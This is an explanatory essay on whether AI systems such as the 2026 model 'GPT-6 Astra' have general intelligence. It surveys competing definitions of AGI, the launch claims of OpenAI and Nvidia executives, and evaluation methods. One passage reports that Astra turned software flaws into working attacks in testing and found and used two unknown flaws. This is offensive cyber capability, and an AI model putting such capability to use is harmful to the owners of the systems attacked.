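# Whether current AI systems have general intelligence or only appear to

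## What is claimed when an AI system is called generally intelligent

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with general intelligence at or above the human level. A chess program can beat every human player but do nothing else, whereas a person who plays chess can also learn to cook, read a contract or look after a child. An AGI would have that wider range. Researchers have not agreed on a more exact definition or on a test. The question became public in September 2026, when Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI (the company that makes ChatGPT), and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, had brought in the age of AGI. Many researchers disagreed.

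Critics mostly grant that Astra succeeds at many tasks, but they question whether the success comes from a general ability. Something else could yield the same scores, such as separate training on each kind of task, and Astra's generality would then be only apparent. Telling the two cases apart takes some knowledge of how these systems work.

### From text prediction to agents

Astra and its rivals are large language models. Each consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that combines them with an input. The input is text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (developers can split images in a similar way). The output is a probability for every possible next token. To write a sentence, the computer draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure.

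Before training, the model's weights are random and its output is gibberish. In the stage called pre-training, developers run the model over an enormous body of text. At each position, the model assigns some probability p to the token that came next, and the training program computes an error, −log p, which is about 1.39 when p is 0.25 and about 0.11 when p is 0.9. The program then adjusts each weight slightly to lower the error, and repeats this process through trillions of tokens. The weights come to encode a good deal of grammar and chemistry, though nobody enters the rules or facts, because both help in guessing text such as the last line of a worked chemistry problem.

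After pre-training, a model continues text, which is not the same as doing what a user asks, so developers train it further. The most relevant method here is reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, a scorer rates each attempt, and the training program changes the weights so that the steps in high-scoring attempts become more likely. The scorer may be a person, another model or a mechanical check, such as whether software passes its tests. Mechanical checks allow far more practice, so the method works best on verifiable tasks, those whose answers a computer can check quickly and reliably. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, reports that OpenAI attributes Astra's abilities to both large-scale pre-training and reinforcement learning meant to teach the model to connect information and carry out increasingly long tasks.

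After training, the developer normally freezes the weights, so conversations do not change them. Any other information the model uses must be in its context window, the stretch of text it can take in at one time. If a user puts the rules of an invented card game in the window, the model will often play by them. This is called in-context learning, and what the model has learned this way is lost when the window is cleared.

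A model by itself only produces text. To make it act, developers wrap it in a harness, a program that runs the model in a loop. The model and harness together are called an agent. The harness sends the model a task and a list of available actions, such as clicking a point on the screen or running a command. The model outputs one of these actions, and the harness carries it out, adds the result (such as a new screenshot or an error message) to the model's context window, and runs the model again. The loop ends when the model's output indicates that the task is finished or when the harness stops it.

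When a long task overflows the context window, the harness needs a way to keep track of earlier work. Usually, it has replaced the history with a summary, which can omit why an earlier fix failed. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, describes a newer method in which the model keeps notes from one window to the next and can search earlier windows.

The claim "Astra can do this" is nearly always about a model and a harness together, and the harness can matter a great deal. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) notes that on one benchmark of unfamiliar games, Astra scored 62.7% in a standard harness and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between requests. Using a harness is as legitimate as a person using a notebook, but if engineers have built the solution to a particular kind of problem into the harness, some of the intelligence the system displays is theirs.

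### Where the term came from

When researchers began using the term "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s, they were aiming at the whole of human intelligence. The successes of the following decades were narrower. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* lists chess playing, medical diagnosis, forecasting and driving, each done by a system with no competence outside its own domain. By the 1990s the larger ambition had become slightly disreputable. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who still pursued it, recalled in Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that people who talked about building thinking machines were considered cranks.

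The term "artificial general intelligence" was coined twice, independently. The physicist Mark Gubrud used it in 1997, in an article about automated weapons and the risks of technology, but almost nobody noticed. In 2001 a group of researchers began planning a book and could not agree on a title. According to a second-hand account in the Chinese outlet Huxiu, *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), the group rejected "Real AI", and few liked "synthetic intelligence". Shane Legg, who had just finished a master's degree and later co-founded the laboratory DeepMind, suggested by email that the title include the word "general", since the book was about machines with general abilities. The group, which included Pei Wang, Peter Voss and Eliezer Yudkowsky, settled on the name in 2002. Around 2005 Gubrud said in an online discussion that he had used it first, and the group confirmed that he had.

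The early group wanted to distinguish its goal from narrow AI. Voss, recalling the group for Fortune (2025), described that goal as a machine that could learn, and then reliably do, any mental task that a competent person could do. The machine would not have to know the task beforehand. Later users kept the name but changed the standard. Some now mean a system as good as any expert at everything, and OpenAI's charter refers to outperforming people at most economically valuable work.

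Musser points out that how general a system is and how well it performs are separate matters. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but narrow. The first large language models were barely articulate, but users could ask them about almost anything. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University cited this breadth in arguing in 2023 that AGI already existed. An announcement of AGI in 2026 could therefore be premature or several years late, depending on the standard used.

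### What Brockman and Huang said

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the press briefing, Brockman imagined people looking back in a couple of years and asking when AGI was created. "I think it might be about this model," he said, and he ended with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). He told reporters that users could decide for themselves whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* (TechRepublic, 2026) quotes his own view: "For me personally, I do think we're there."

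Brockman hedged nearly everything else. He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to the news site The New Stack, which Siegler quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said that people have their own definitions of AGI, that the moment he once expected everyone to agree on never came, and that the model to cross most people's threshold might be Astra, the one before it or the one after.

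A reporter at the briefing asked whether this was a formal declaration. According to Huxiu, Brockman answered that the term no longer had any bearing on OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and had become more of a mission-level or spiritual concept. Under the earlier contract, a declaration of AGI by OpenAI's board would have cut off Microsoft's rights to later technology. In April 2026 the two companies replaced that trigger with fixed dates, so OpenAI's use of the term five months later had no effect on the agreement. However, OpenAI did not claim AGI in its launch announcement, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (Information Age, 2026).

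Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote on X on Sunday 6 September that "AGI has arrived". He congratulated OpenAI and said that more than 100,000 Nvidia chips were behind Astra, with 400,000 to follow. Roytburg (2026) reports in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that he deleted an earlier version of the post, which said 300,000. Huang was replying to the head of the company that built OpenAI's Texas data centre. Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI that February, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). TechSpot reports that he had said much the same about a different product in March, and had since called the milestone senseless on an earnings call.

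Neither man tied the claim to a definition or a test. The AGI Society, an association of researchers in the field, made this its main complaint. The Next Web reported that Brockman was using the definition in OpenAI's charter, but the phrase it quoted, "systems generally smarter than humans", comes from other OpenAI statements. The charter's definition concerns economically valuable work, and neither wording appears in the remarks that the press quoted from him. The obvious test would have been GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark for economically valuable work, but TechRepublic noted that the launch materials left it out.

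Huang at least had a definition on record. Fox Business, in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, reports that he and Nvidia had earlier used "AGI" to mean a system with top-tier scores on professional and standardised exams. His post did not mention that definition, and it would not have helped much, since models were doing well on such exams years before Astra. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", as quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. The two statements cannot be checked as they stand. Checking them requires the missing definition and, as the AI evaluation specialist Rebecca Johnson put it to Information Age, an account of which humans the system must match, at what, and with what tools.

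### What "only apparent" can mean

People who say a system only looks general can mean at least four different things, and evidence for one may be useless for another.

Some who say that a system only appears generally intelligent mean that it is a bundle of narrow abilities. A single menu that opened a chess engine, a translator and a tax program would cover many tasks, but nobody would call the menu intelligent. Reinforcement learning on one kind of office work after another could produce a system closer to such a bundle than it appears, and OpenAI says that Astra had targeted training for professional environments. Results on kinds of task that the developers never trained for can help settle whether a system is a bundle, and so can its pattern of failures. A long list of high scores can't, because a large enough bundle would earn the same scores. Toby Walsh of the University of New South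 Wales told Information Age that he would eat his hat if Astra did not fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do, and one would expect such gaps in a bundle.

On the other side, Agüera y Arcas argues that predicting text is called a narrow task but is a broad one, because doing it well takes knowledge of nearly everything people write about. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI's staff had written detailed instructions to show earlier models how to do things the company's way, and that Astra now does worse with many of them than without. He attributes this to Astra finding better approaches by itself. This is suggestive, but it is an anecdote from the company selling the model, and the work probably resembles Astra's training. The AGI Society cautions that abilities spread over several systems do not add up to one general system. OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous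 question about the equations of fluid flow, came from an unreleased model stronger than Astra, and Astra formalised and verified it.

Another objection is that the system recalls answers when it seems to reason. This can be tested by comparing its performance on older questions with its performance on questions that cannot have been in its training data. OpenAI made such a comparison using ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI worried that exposure to historical flaws might have affected the result, so it built a second set from flaws of the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on the second set, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. Recall may not explain the whole drop, since the recent flaws may be harder to exploit. During the same evaluation, Astra also found and used two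 previously unknown flaws, which it could not have recalled.

Another complaint is that the system stops learning when its training ends. Huxiu reports that testers saw Astra invent its own shorthand for tracking the position in unfamiliar games, then lose it when the game ended. Brockman thinks it matters whether the system adapts to its user, not how, and that notes on a scratchpad have turned out to go "unreasonably far". The disagreement depends on what notes can store. They can obviously store a fact, such as a client's preference for metric units, but it is less clear that they can store a skill, as practice does for a violinist. A single session, however impressive, is little evidence either way. Testing this requires following the system's work over weeks, comparing its late performance with its early performance, and checking that older skills have survived.

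The last charge is that a system works by the wrong kind of process. A critic can hold this while accepting that the system solves new problems and keeps what it learns. In people, language is a separate faculty, and some patients who lose it through brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas says that language models have no such clean division between language and reasoning. The parties dispute whether that counts against the models. Test scores are only indirect evidence about the process. Examining the computations inside the network, and altering them to see what changes, gives more direct evidence. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects to something easier to measure, the amount of data and computing power these systems use. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the entire internet first, or use vast computing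 power on the simplest query.

A person with severe amnesia can reason well about a new problem and remember nothing of it the next day, so a failure to retain things is not evidence that the reasoning was fake.

Consciousness is also a separate question from general intelligence. Agüera y Arcas says that many people who now use the term "AGI" are really asking whether a machine is conscious or has a soul. But a system could have general abilities without any experience, and tests of ability do not settle whether it is conscious.

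## Choosing a definition of general intelligence

Brockman and Huang gave no definition of AGI, so anyone checking their claims has to choose one. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts existing definitions by whether a system must already be able to do the tasks or only be able to learn them, and by whether those tasks include everything conceivable, everything humans can do, or only what matters to people. A bright new employee on the first day of a job might pass a definition based on learning but would fail one that requires already being able to do the work.

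### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg, who had suggested the word "general" for the field's name, and Marcus Hutter proposed the definition with the widest range of tasks. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they compared psychologists' definitions and condensed them into one: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned the phrase into a formula:

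Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent. Formally it is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- μ is an environment, such as a game or a puzzle. It answers each action with an observation and a reward.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1.
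- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen computer, called the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment with a 10-bit program counts about a thousand times as much as one with a 20-bit program.
- Σ means that one adds up the results for all the environments that a computer could in principle simulate. Legg and Hutter call this set E.
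- Υ, the total, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The environments in E need weights because there are infinitely many of them, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight to reward agents that prefer the simplest explanation of what they have seen. For example, a sensible person would continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

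Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, scores very low on Legg and Hutter's formula. It does very well in one environment, which has a small weight, and fails in nearly all the others. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards would score higher. However, the formula has no pass mark, and Legg and Hutter did not know how well a person would do. They thought people might not score very high compared with some learning programs, because much of the brain is specialised for the human senses.

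Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) offers a computable substitute. The choice of reference machine is a worse problem. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that, for any single environment, some reference machine makes that environment determine almost all of an agent's score. If a machine has a one-bit program for chess and needs at least 20 extra bits for everything else, chess has a weight of one half, all other environments together weigh less than a millionth, and Deep Blue is close to the most intelligent agent possible. Legg and Hutter reply that K differs only by a small constant between reasonable machines, but a constant of ten bits changes a weight by a factor of about a thousand. Requiring the simplest possible reference machine would remove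 the contrived cases, but it wouldn't show that the simplest machine is the right one.

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) adds that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less determine nearly the whole score, although almost all environments are more complex. A hundred bits is about a dozen letters of text. Describing an office or a laboratory would take far more, so a high score would show little about how an agent copes with either.

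### Learning efficiency and the artificial scientist

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests of unfamiliar puzzles, argued in 2019 that skill is the wrong thing to measure, because a developer can give a system skill by building in the solution or supplying enormous amounts of practice. He defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, which depends on the range of tasks under consideration (scope), what the system brings to a task before it starts (priors), the practice it gets (experience), and how far the situations in the test differ from those it has already met (generalisation difficulty).

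To meet Chollet's definition, a system must learn a wide range of new tasks at least as efficiently as people do, after allowing for what each already knew. Suppose two systems reach the same standard at a new card game, one after twenty hands and the other after twenty million. If they started with the same knowledge, the faster learner is more intelligent. If its programmers had given it a good strategy beforehand, the comparison shows very little. Prior knowledge is hard to allow for in a person, and harder in a model trained on trillions of words.

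In *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025), Michael Timothy Bennett of the Australian National University objects to both measures. He notes that Chollet's formal version also relies on Kolmogorov complexity, and that both measures treat intelligence as a property of software. A system's success depends on its software, the hardware that turns the software into behaviour, and the surroundings in which someone judges that success. Changing the hardware or surroundings can change the result even if the software stays the same. Similarly, a different harness raised Astra's score on the ARC games.

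Bennett prefers to define intelligence as adaptation with limited resources, an idea he takes from Pei Wang. One system is more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can and some more. An AGI is then a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. Such an artificial scientist would have to decide which questions deserve attention, then plan and perform useful experiments. It would need motives of its own, a grasp of cause and effect, and judgment about when to stop exploring and use what it knows.

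This standard is demanding and fairly concrete, but the ordering behind it leaves most pairs of systems unranked. A model may prove theorems that a given chemist can't, while the chemist can fix a leaking pump in the laboratory. Neither can do everything the other can, so neither counts as more adaptable.

### Definitions with a human yardstick

In 2023, Legg and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed "Levels of AGI", a grid of breadth against performance. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, classes Deep Blue as narrow and strong, and suggests the early language model GPT-2 as an example of a general but weak system. A general system counts as "competent AGI" when it matches the 50th percentile of skilled humans over a wide range of non-physical tasks, and as "expert AGI" when it matches the 90th. At the highest level, it outperforms all humans. The tasks include metacognitive ones, such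 as planning and judging how far to trust one's own answer.

The paper's 2025 update already classified existing systems as "emerging AGI", the level below "competent". Someone could therefore be right under this definition that AGI has arrived, while claiming almost nothing about what those systems can do.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a ...". Its many authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and Gary Marcus, one of the field's best-known sceptics. The paper takes ten abilities from a standard psychological theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and weights them equally in a total score. GPT-5 scored 57%, and a system would need 100% to count as AGI. The definition leaves out physical skills, specialised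 professional know-how and the combined knowledge of all educated people, and the paper calls its target "human-level AI, not economy-level AI".

OpenAI's charter sets an economy-level target of "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". How the system does the work is irrelevant, so a large enough bundle of narrow programs would qualify. The word "most" could refer to hours worked, wages paid or kinds of job, and each gives a different threshold. Todd takes the definition to mean that an employer would prefer the AI for almost any job, which is stricter than the charter's wording. Goldfeder and colleagues object that nobody could assess such a system without testing it on an ever-growing list of tasks. That seems too pessimistic, since a fair sample of jobs would be enough.

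People have also changed the range of tasks that AGI must cover. According to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, AGI at first meant a machine that could do anything a person could, including making coffee or fixing a car. When robotics fell behind, most of the field narrowed this to tasks done on a computer, and more recently some have narrowed it again to the economically valuable ones.

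### Whether humans have general intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include Yann LeCun of New York University, another pioneer of neural networks, reject human intelligence as the standard because they argue that it is not general in any meaningful way. Evolution fitted people for the tasks that kept them alive, and people overestimate their range because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. Chess has turned out to be much easier for computers than walking, although it seems harder to people. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player in history, but it is not particularly difficult to write a program that beats him, and we call him good at chess only because other people are worse.

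Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to perform well at every conceivable task, which nobody claims people have. Elon Musk agreed with him. Hassabis says brains are general in the same way as a Turing machine (an idealised computer), because they could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. LeCun and his co-authors answer that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, so people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

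Hassabis's appeal to unlimited resources is weak. Legg and Hutter had already noted that a system could eventually solve a problem by trying a vast number of solutions, which might take little intelligence. A program that did only that would also be general in the Turing-machine sense. But he is right about the distinction. Carlsen can hold a conversation and learn a new board game from its rulebook, and the chess program can do neither. The early AGI group wanted a word for this difference, which is real even if there are countless other tasks that neither Carlsen nor the program can do.

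LeCun and his co-authors expect the objection that they are arguing about a word, and reply that a word matters when it names the goal of a whole field. They propose the goal of "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that people do and can also take on useful tasks that people cannot do. An advantage of this definition is that researchers can measure how fast a system learns something new. However, somebody has to decide which tasks are important, and that list is as open-ended as the one they criticise in OpenAI's definition.

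### Why the range of tasks has to be stated

A mathematical argument that no system can be general without qualification starts from the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published for optimisation in 1997 and which have counterparts for learning. Averaged over all possible problems, with each given the same weight, every learning method does equally well. For example, suppose three closed boxes each hold a black or a white ball, with all eight arrangements equally likely. A learner opens two boxes and guesses the colour in the third. The first two colours carry no information about the third, so every guessing rule is right half the time.

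A learner can do better than chance only if the problems have some structure and its assumptions suit that structure. The real world has plenty of structure. Legg and Hutter's preference for simple environments is one guess about what that structure is like, so the theorems do not refute their formula. LeCun and his co-authors use the theorems to argue that a system which spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each. Their argument assumes that effort spent on one task does not help with others, but learning to read helps with both law and cooking.

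Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, builds the dependence on tasks into the definition. The statement "A is an AGI" becomes AGI(A | 𝒯, μ, Π, B), where A is the system and 𝒯 the family of admissible tasks. The symbol μ, which stood for an environment in Legg and Hutter's formula, is here a probability distribution that fixes how often each task comes up. Π measures performance, and B is a budget of computing power, memory, practice, time and tools. To qualify, the system must satisfy nine conditions, including transfer of learning between tasks and accurate confidence in its own answers. The breadth condition is

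P(Π(τ, A; B) ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ

for a task τ drawn at random from μ. The pass mark is θ and the tolerated failure rate is δ. With δ at 0.05, the system must pass at least 95% of the tasks drawn.

Majumdar's first theorem is that the same system can be an AGI under one distribution of tasks but not under another. To prove it, he takes one task the system does well and one it does badly, and makes each the only task in its own distribution. A single task is a strange test of breadth. The proof is also incomplete, because the transfer and tool-use conditions require an improvement, which a high score on one task does not establish. The general point still holds, but whether someone is a "good driver" also depends on the roads, and nobody regards that term as meaningless for that reason.

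In another theorem, Majumdar says that arbitrarily small changes to the task distribution can take away a system's status as an AGI. But his proof requires a change larger than δ, so it doesn't cover arbitrarily small changes when some failures are tolerated. A tiny shift can then take away the label only if the system is already at the limit. For example, a system that fails 1% of its tasks under a rule that tolerates 5% loses the label only if at least four percentage points of the probability move onto tasks it fails.

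He also uses a 1953 theorem by Henry Rice to show that no program could read the description of any system and always decide correctly whether it is an AGI. He concludes that a system cannot certify its own generality, and that plans for self-improvement that depend on such a certificate are ill-posed. The same theorem rules out a universal checker for whether programs sort lists correctly, but engineers still test sorting programs by running them on sample lists. An evaluator can likewise run an AI system on a sample of tasks and estimate its failure rate.

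None of this refutes AGI. Majumdar says that unqualified claims are undefined rather than false, and his objection to predicting when AGI will arrive applies to predictions that don't state the tasks. A claim that does state them might be that, with a web browser and $1,000 of computing, a system does at least as well as the median paid worker on 90% of tasks drawn at random from American remote jobs. An evaluator could test this claim by sampling those tasks, but "AGI has arrived" doesn't specify any tasks to sample.

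### Judging GPT-6 Astra

On 10 September 2026, a week after Astra's release, the AGI Society compared the public evidence with the tests that researchers had proposed. It found no generally accepted test for AGI. It relied on results from earlier GPT models for Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine must pass for human in conversation, and for the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something its designers cannot explain. Astra had no direct results on several other proposed dimensions of intelligence. The table applies the definitions above to the evidence available that autumn.

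| Definition | Does Astra meet it? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | No verdict, since there is no pass mark | Any estimate of Astra's score |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency (Chollet) | Yes for one set of games, open elsewhere | A comparison that allows for what Astra learned in training |
| Levels of AGI (Google DeepMind) | "Emerging", yes; "competent", open | Percentiles against skilled adults on many kinds of task |
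| Well-educated adult (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Open | A score for Astra on all ten abilities |
| Most economically valuable work (OpenAI) | Not shown | A comparison with paid workers over a fair sample of jobs |
| Artificial scientist (Bennett) | Not shown | Experiments that Astra chooses, plans and performs |
| Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (LeCun and co-authors) | No verdict | A list of the important tasks |

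Astra does best under Chollet's definition. On 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, it needed fewer actions than the median person. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that counting actions shows how much experience of a game the system needed, which a simple completion rate does not. The count is therefore a good measure of experience, one of Chollet's four ingredients, but it does not account for priors, and the test's scope is a single family of games. Toby Walsh told Information Age that the test measures fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency, a very specific part of AGI.

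OpenAI's figures for other kinds of work are uneven. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. On two benchmarks for agents, it scored 59.3% (Agents' Last Exam) and 41.4% (AutomationBench). OpenAI revised five of its launch figures afterwards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, so they warrant some caution. Even if every figure is right, the scores are percentages of tasks completed, not percentiles among skilled people. A skilled worker might score 30% or 95% on AutomationBench, so these scores cannot place Astra above "emerging" on the DeepMind grid or show that it outperforms people at most paid work.

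Under the well-educated adult definition, whether an AI system has general intelligence may depend on memory. The ability to store new long-term memories makes up 10% of the total score, and GPT-5 scored zero on it. Unless Astra's searchable notes receive credit for this ability, it cannot score above 90%, however good it is at mathematics.

Current AI systems seem further from meeting Bennett's standard. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), which appeared the month before Astra, judged that human scientists were still better at physical work, flexibility and telling important questions from merely tractable ones. After using Astra, Ben Goertzel told Musser that it lacked a creative spark and did nothing he could not do himself, though it worked faster. His opinion is informal evidence from one user, but it concerns the relevant ability. Choosing a good problem is a different ability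 from solving one that someone else has chosen, as Astra does on FrontierMath.

People who accept every number above can still disagree about whether current AI systems have general intelligence, because the answer depends on the definition. The verdict is favourable under definitions that require modest ability across a broad range of tasks, or quick learning in a small world. It is unfavourable or uncertain under definitions that require dependable work across many occupations, or research that the system directs itself.

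### How the choice goes wrong

A definition chosen after the result is known can easily be made to fit it. When Huang declared AGI in March 2026, TechSpot reports, he cited the popularity of AI agents rather than his earlier exam-based definition. In September he cited Astra. If the reason changes with each product, no product could have shown the claim to be wrong.

Sceptics can do the same thing in reverse. In April 2026, when the best models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported that the test's makers had promised it would give that warning. In September, when models had nearly maxed out the test, its makers cautioned that this was not proof of AGI. That looks like a retreat, but Chollet himself had made a more modest claim in April, that a rapid rise in scores would represent real progress towards AGI, and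 the September caution doesn't contradict it.

Forrester, a consultancy that accepts Astra as a barely competent AGI, makes this accusation against Marcus. Marcus helped write the well-educated adult definition, and after Huang's post he turned to ten much harder tasks, several of which Forrester thinks would take superintelligence. But he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed those tasks in a bet at the end of 2024, and had said that success at eight or more would be strong evidence of generality. The tasks predate both Astra and the definition he is supposed to have abandoned, so he did not invent them to exclude Astra. Still, he has endorsed two standards, and Astra is much closer to meeting one than the other. When Astra came out, he wrote that no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten tasks, as far as he knew (his remarks are reproduced in a forum thread, *On Progress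 Toward AGI*).

A reader can usually detect this error by checking when the definition appeared, whether the same person used it before the result, and what result would have led that person to say the system lacked general intelligence. Developers can still prepare for a known test when the definition is fixed early, so *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* proposes that a judge design tasks that neither the AI nor the human it is compared with has seen before.

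The opposite mistake is to set a standard that no individual human meets and then conclude that a system that fails it lacks the kind of intelligence people have. If each task has its own skilled comparison group, the "competent" level of the DeepMind grid requires a system to match the median surgeon on medical questions, the median lawyer on contracts and the median programmer on code, which no person does. OpenAI's definition also sets a standard that no individual meets. Both are sensible for predicting how AI will affect employment, where it competes with the whole workforce, but a system that falls short of them is not necessarily less general than a person.

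Even the well-educated adult definition can exclude people, although it was designed not to. It gives a tenth of the score to hearing, including speech recognition and a sense of rhythm. A deaf professor would score below 100%, but nobody would conclude that the professor lacked general intelligence.

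## Deciding whether behaviour is enough or the mechanism must be examined

Most of the definitions in the last section mention only what a system can do. OpenAI's charter doesn't specify how the work gets done, and Legg and Hutter's formula adds up an agent's rewards regardless of how it obtained them. Anyone who adopts such a definition doesn't need to examine the mechanism. But people who call Astra's generality only apparent often suspect that its scores come from remembered answers or a collection of narrow tricks, which is a suspicion about the mechanism.

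### The argument from behaviour

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) makes the classic argument for judging by behaviour. In its imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, a person and a machine, and tries to tell which is which. Turing proposed the game to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would be right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes. GPT-4.5 far exceeded that prediction in 2025, when judges took it for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual humans, according to an article by Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego.

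Turing saw that the imitation game was unfair to machines, since one that thought quite differently from a person might lose. He called this a strong objection, but said it would not matter if a machine did play well. On his view, success is good evidence of thinking, while failure shows little. He also wanted to admit machines whose builders could not satisfactorily describe how they worked, as is now the case with language models.

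On 2 February 2026, *Nature* published a comment by four San Diego scholars, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who work in philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and data science. They argued that language models already had general intelligence. They pointed out that people infer a colleague's understanding from conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside the colleague's head, and that no single test decides the matter. Chen and his co-authors want to judge machines the same way.

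They look for breadth, meaning ability in several domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance in each. They sort the evidence into three levels. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation, which is roughly what Turing's game tests. The next is expert work, such as winning gold medals in olympiads, solving doctoral-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. They judged that the best models had reached the first two levels, and that few humans reach the third. They add that general intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every task, a humanlike design or superhuman ability.

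Much of the comment answers objections. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a philosophy site's report with readers' responses, reproduces several of these answers:

- Language models have no body. Neither would an alien who talked to us by radio, and people would call the alien intelligent.
- They do not set their own goals. The Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that answers correctly whenever someone asks, would not either.
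- They need far more data than a child. A chess master who took ten years to get there plays as well as one who took a single year.
- They assert falsehoods. People also have false memories and biases, and state them confidently.
- They have no model of the world. Having one, the authors say, requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances differed.

The philosopher Daniel Story noticed that the comment defines general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, then dismisses requiring bodily tasks as an "anthropocentric bias". That definition is itself anthropocentric. The chess answer compares finished skill, so it convinces only people who already think skill is what counts. Under Chollet's definition, the one-year player is more intelligent if both players started with the same knowledge and practised equally hard. The oracle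 shows that a system can be useful and accurate without goals, but it would fail Bennett's test because his artificial scientist has to choose its own questions.

The answer about falsehoods leaves out a measurable difference in how well professors and models can identify their own likely errors. A reader of Daily Nous observed that a philosophy professor can usually say which parts of an answer are shaky, and that one could check those warnings against the professor's actual errors. One could do the same for a model.

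*Turing cycles* (2026), a short reply by a blogger, objects to the question itself because human-level intelligence is a mix of related abilities, so the answer may be yes in one sense and no in another. That is a reason to say which abilities one means, as the last section recommended. Chen and his co-authors do at least list the abilities they mean.

### What the published replies add

*Nature* printed several responses, including one by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus. The longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argues that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, for example, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, even photographs they had not seen before, but nobody concludes that the pigeons could reason flexibly about people.

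Their modern example compares people and language models as judges of whether news sources are reliable. The final ratings often agreed, but where the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold a verdict, while the models tended to give a confident one. This difference matters to anyone relying on a model's judgment, but it is still a difference in behaviour. The researchers found it by looking at more of the output than the final rating, so it supports better behavioural tests at least as much as it supports examining the models' internal mechanisms.

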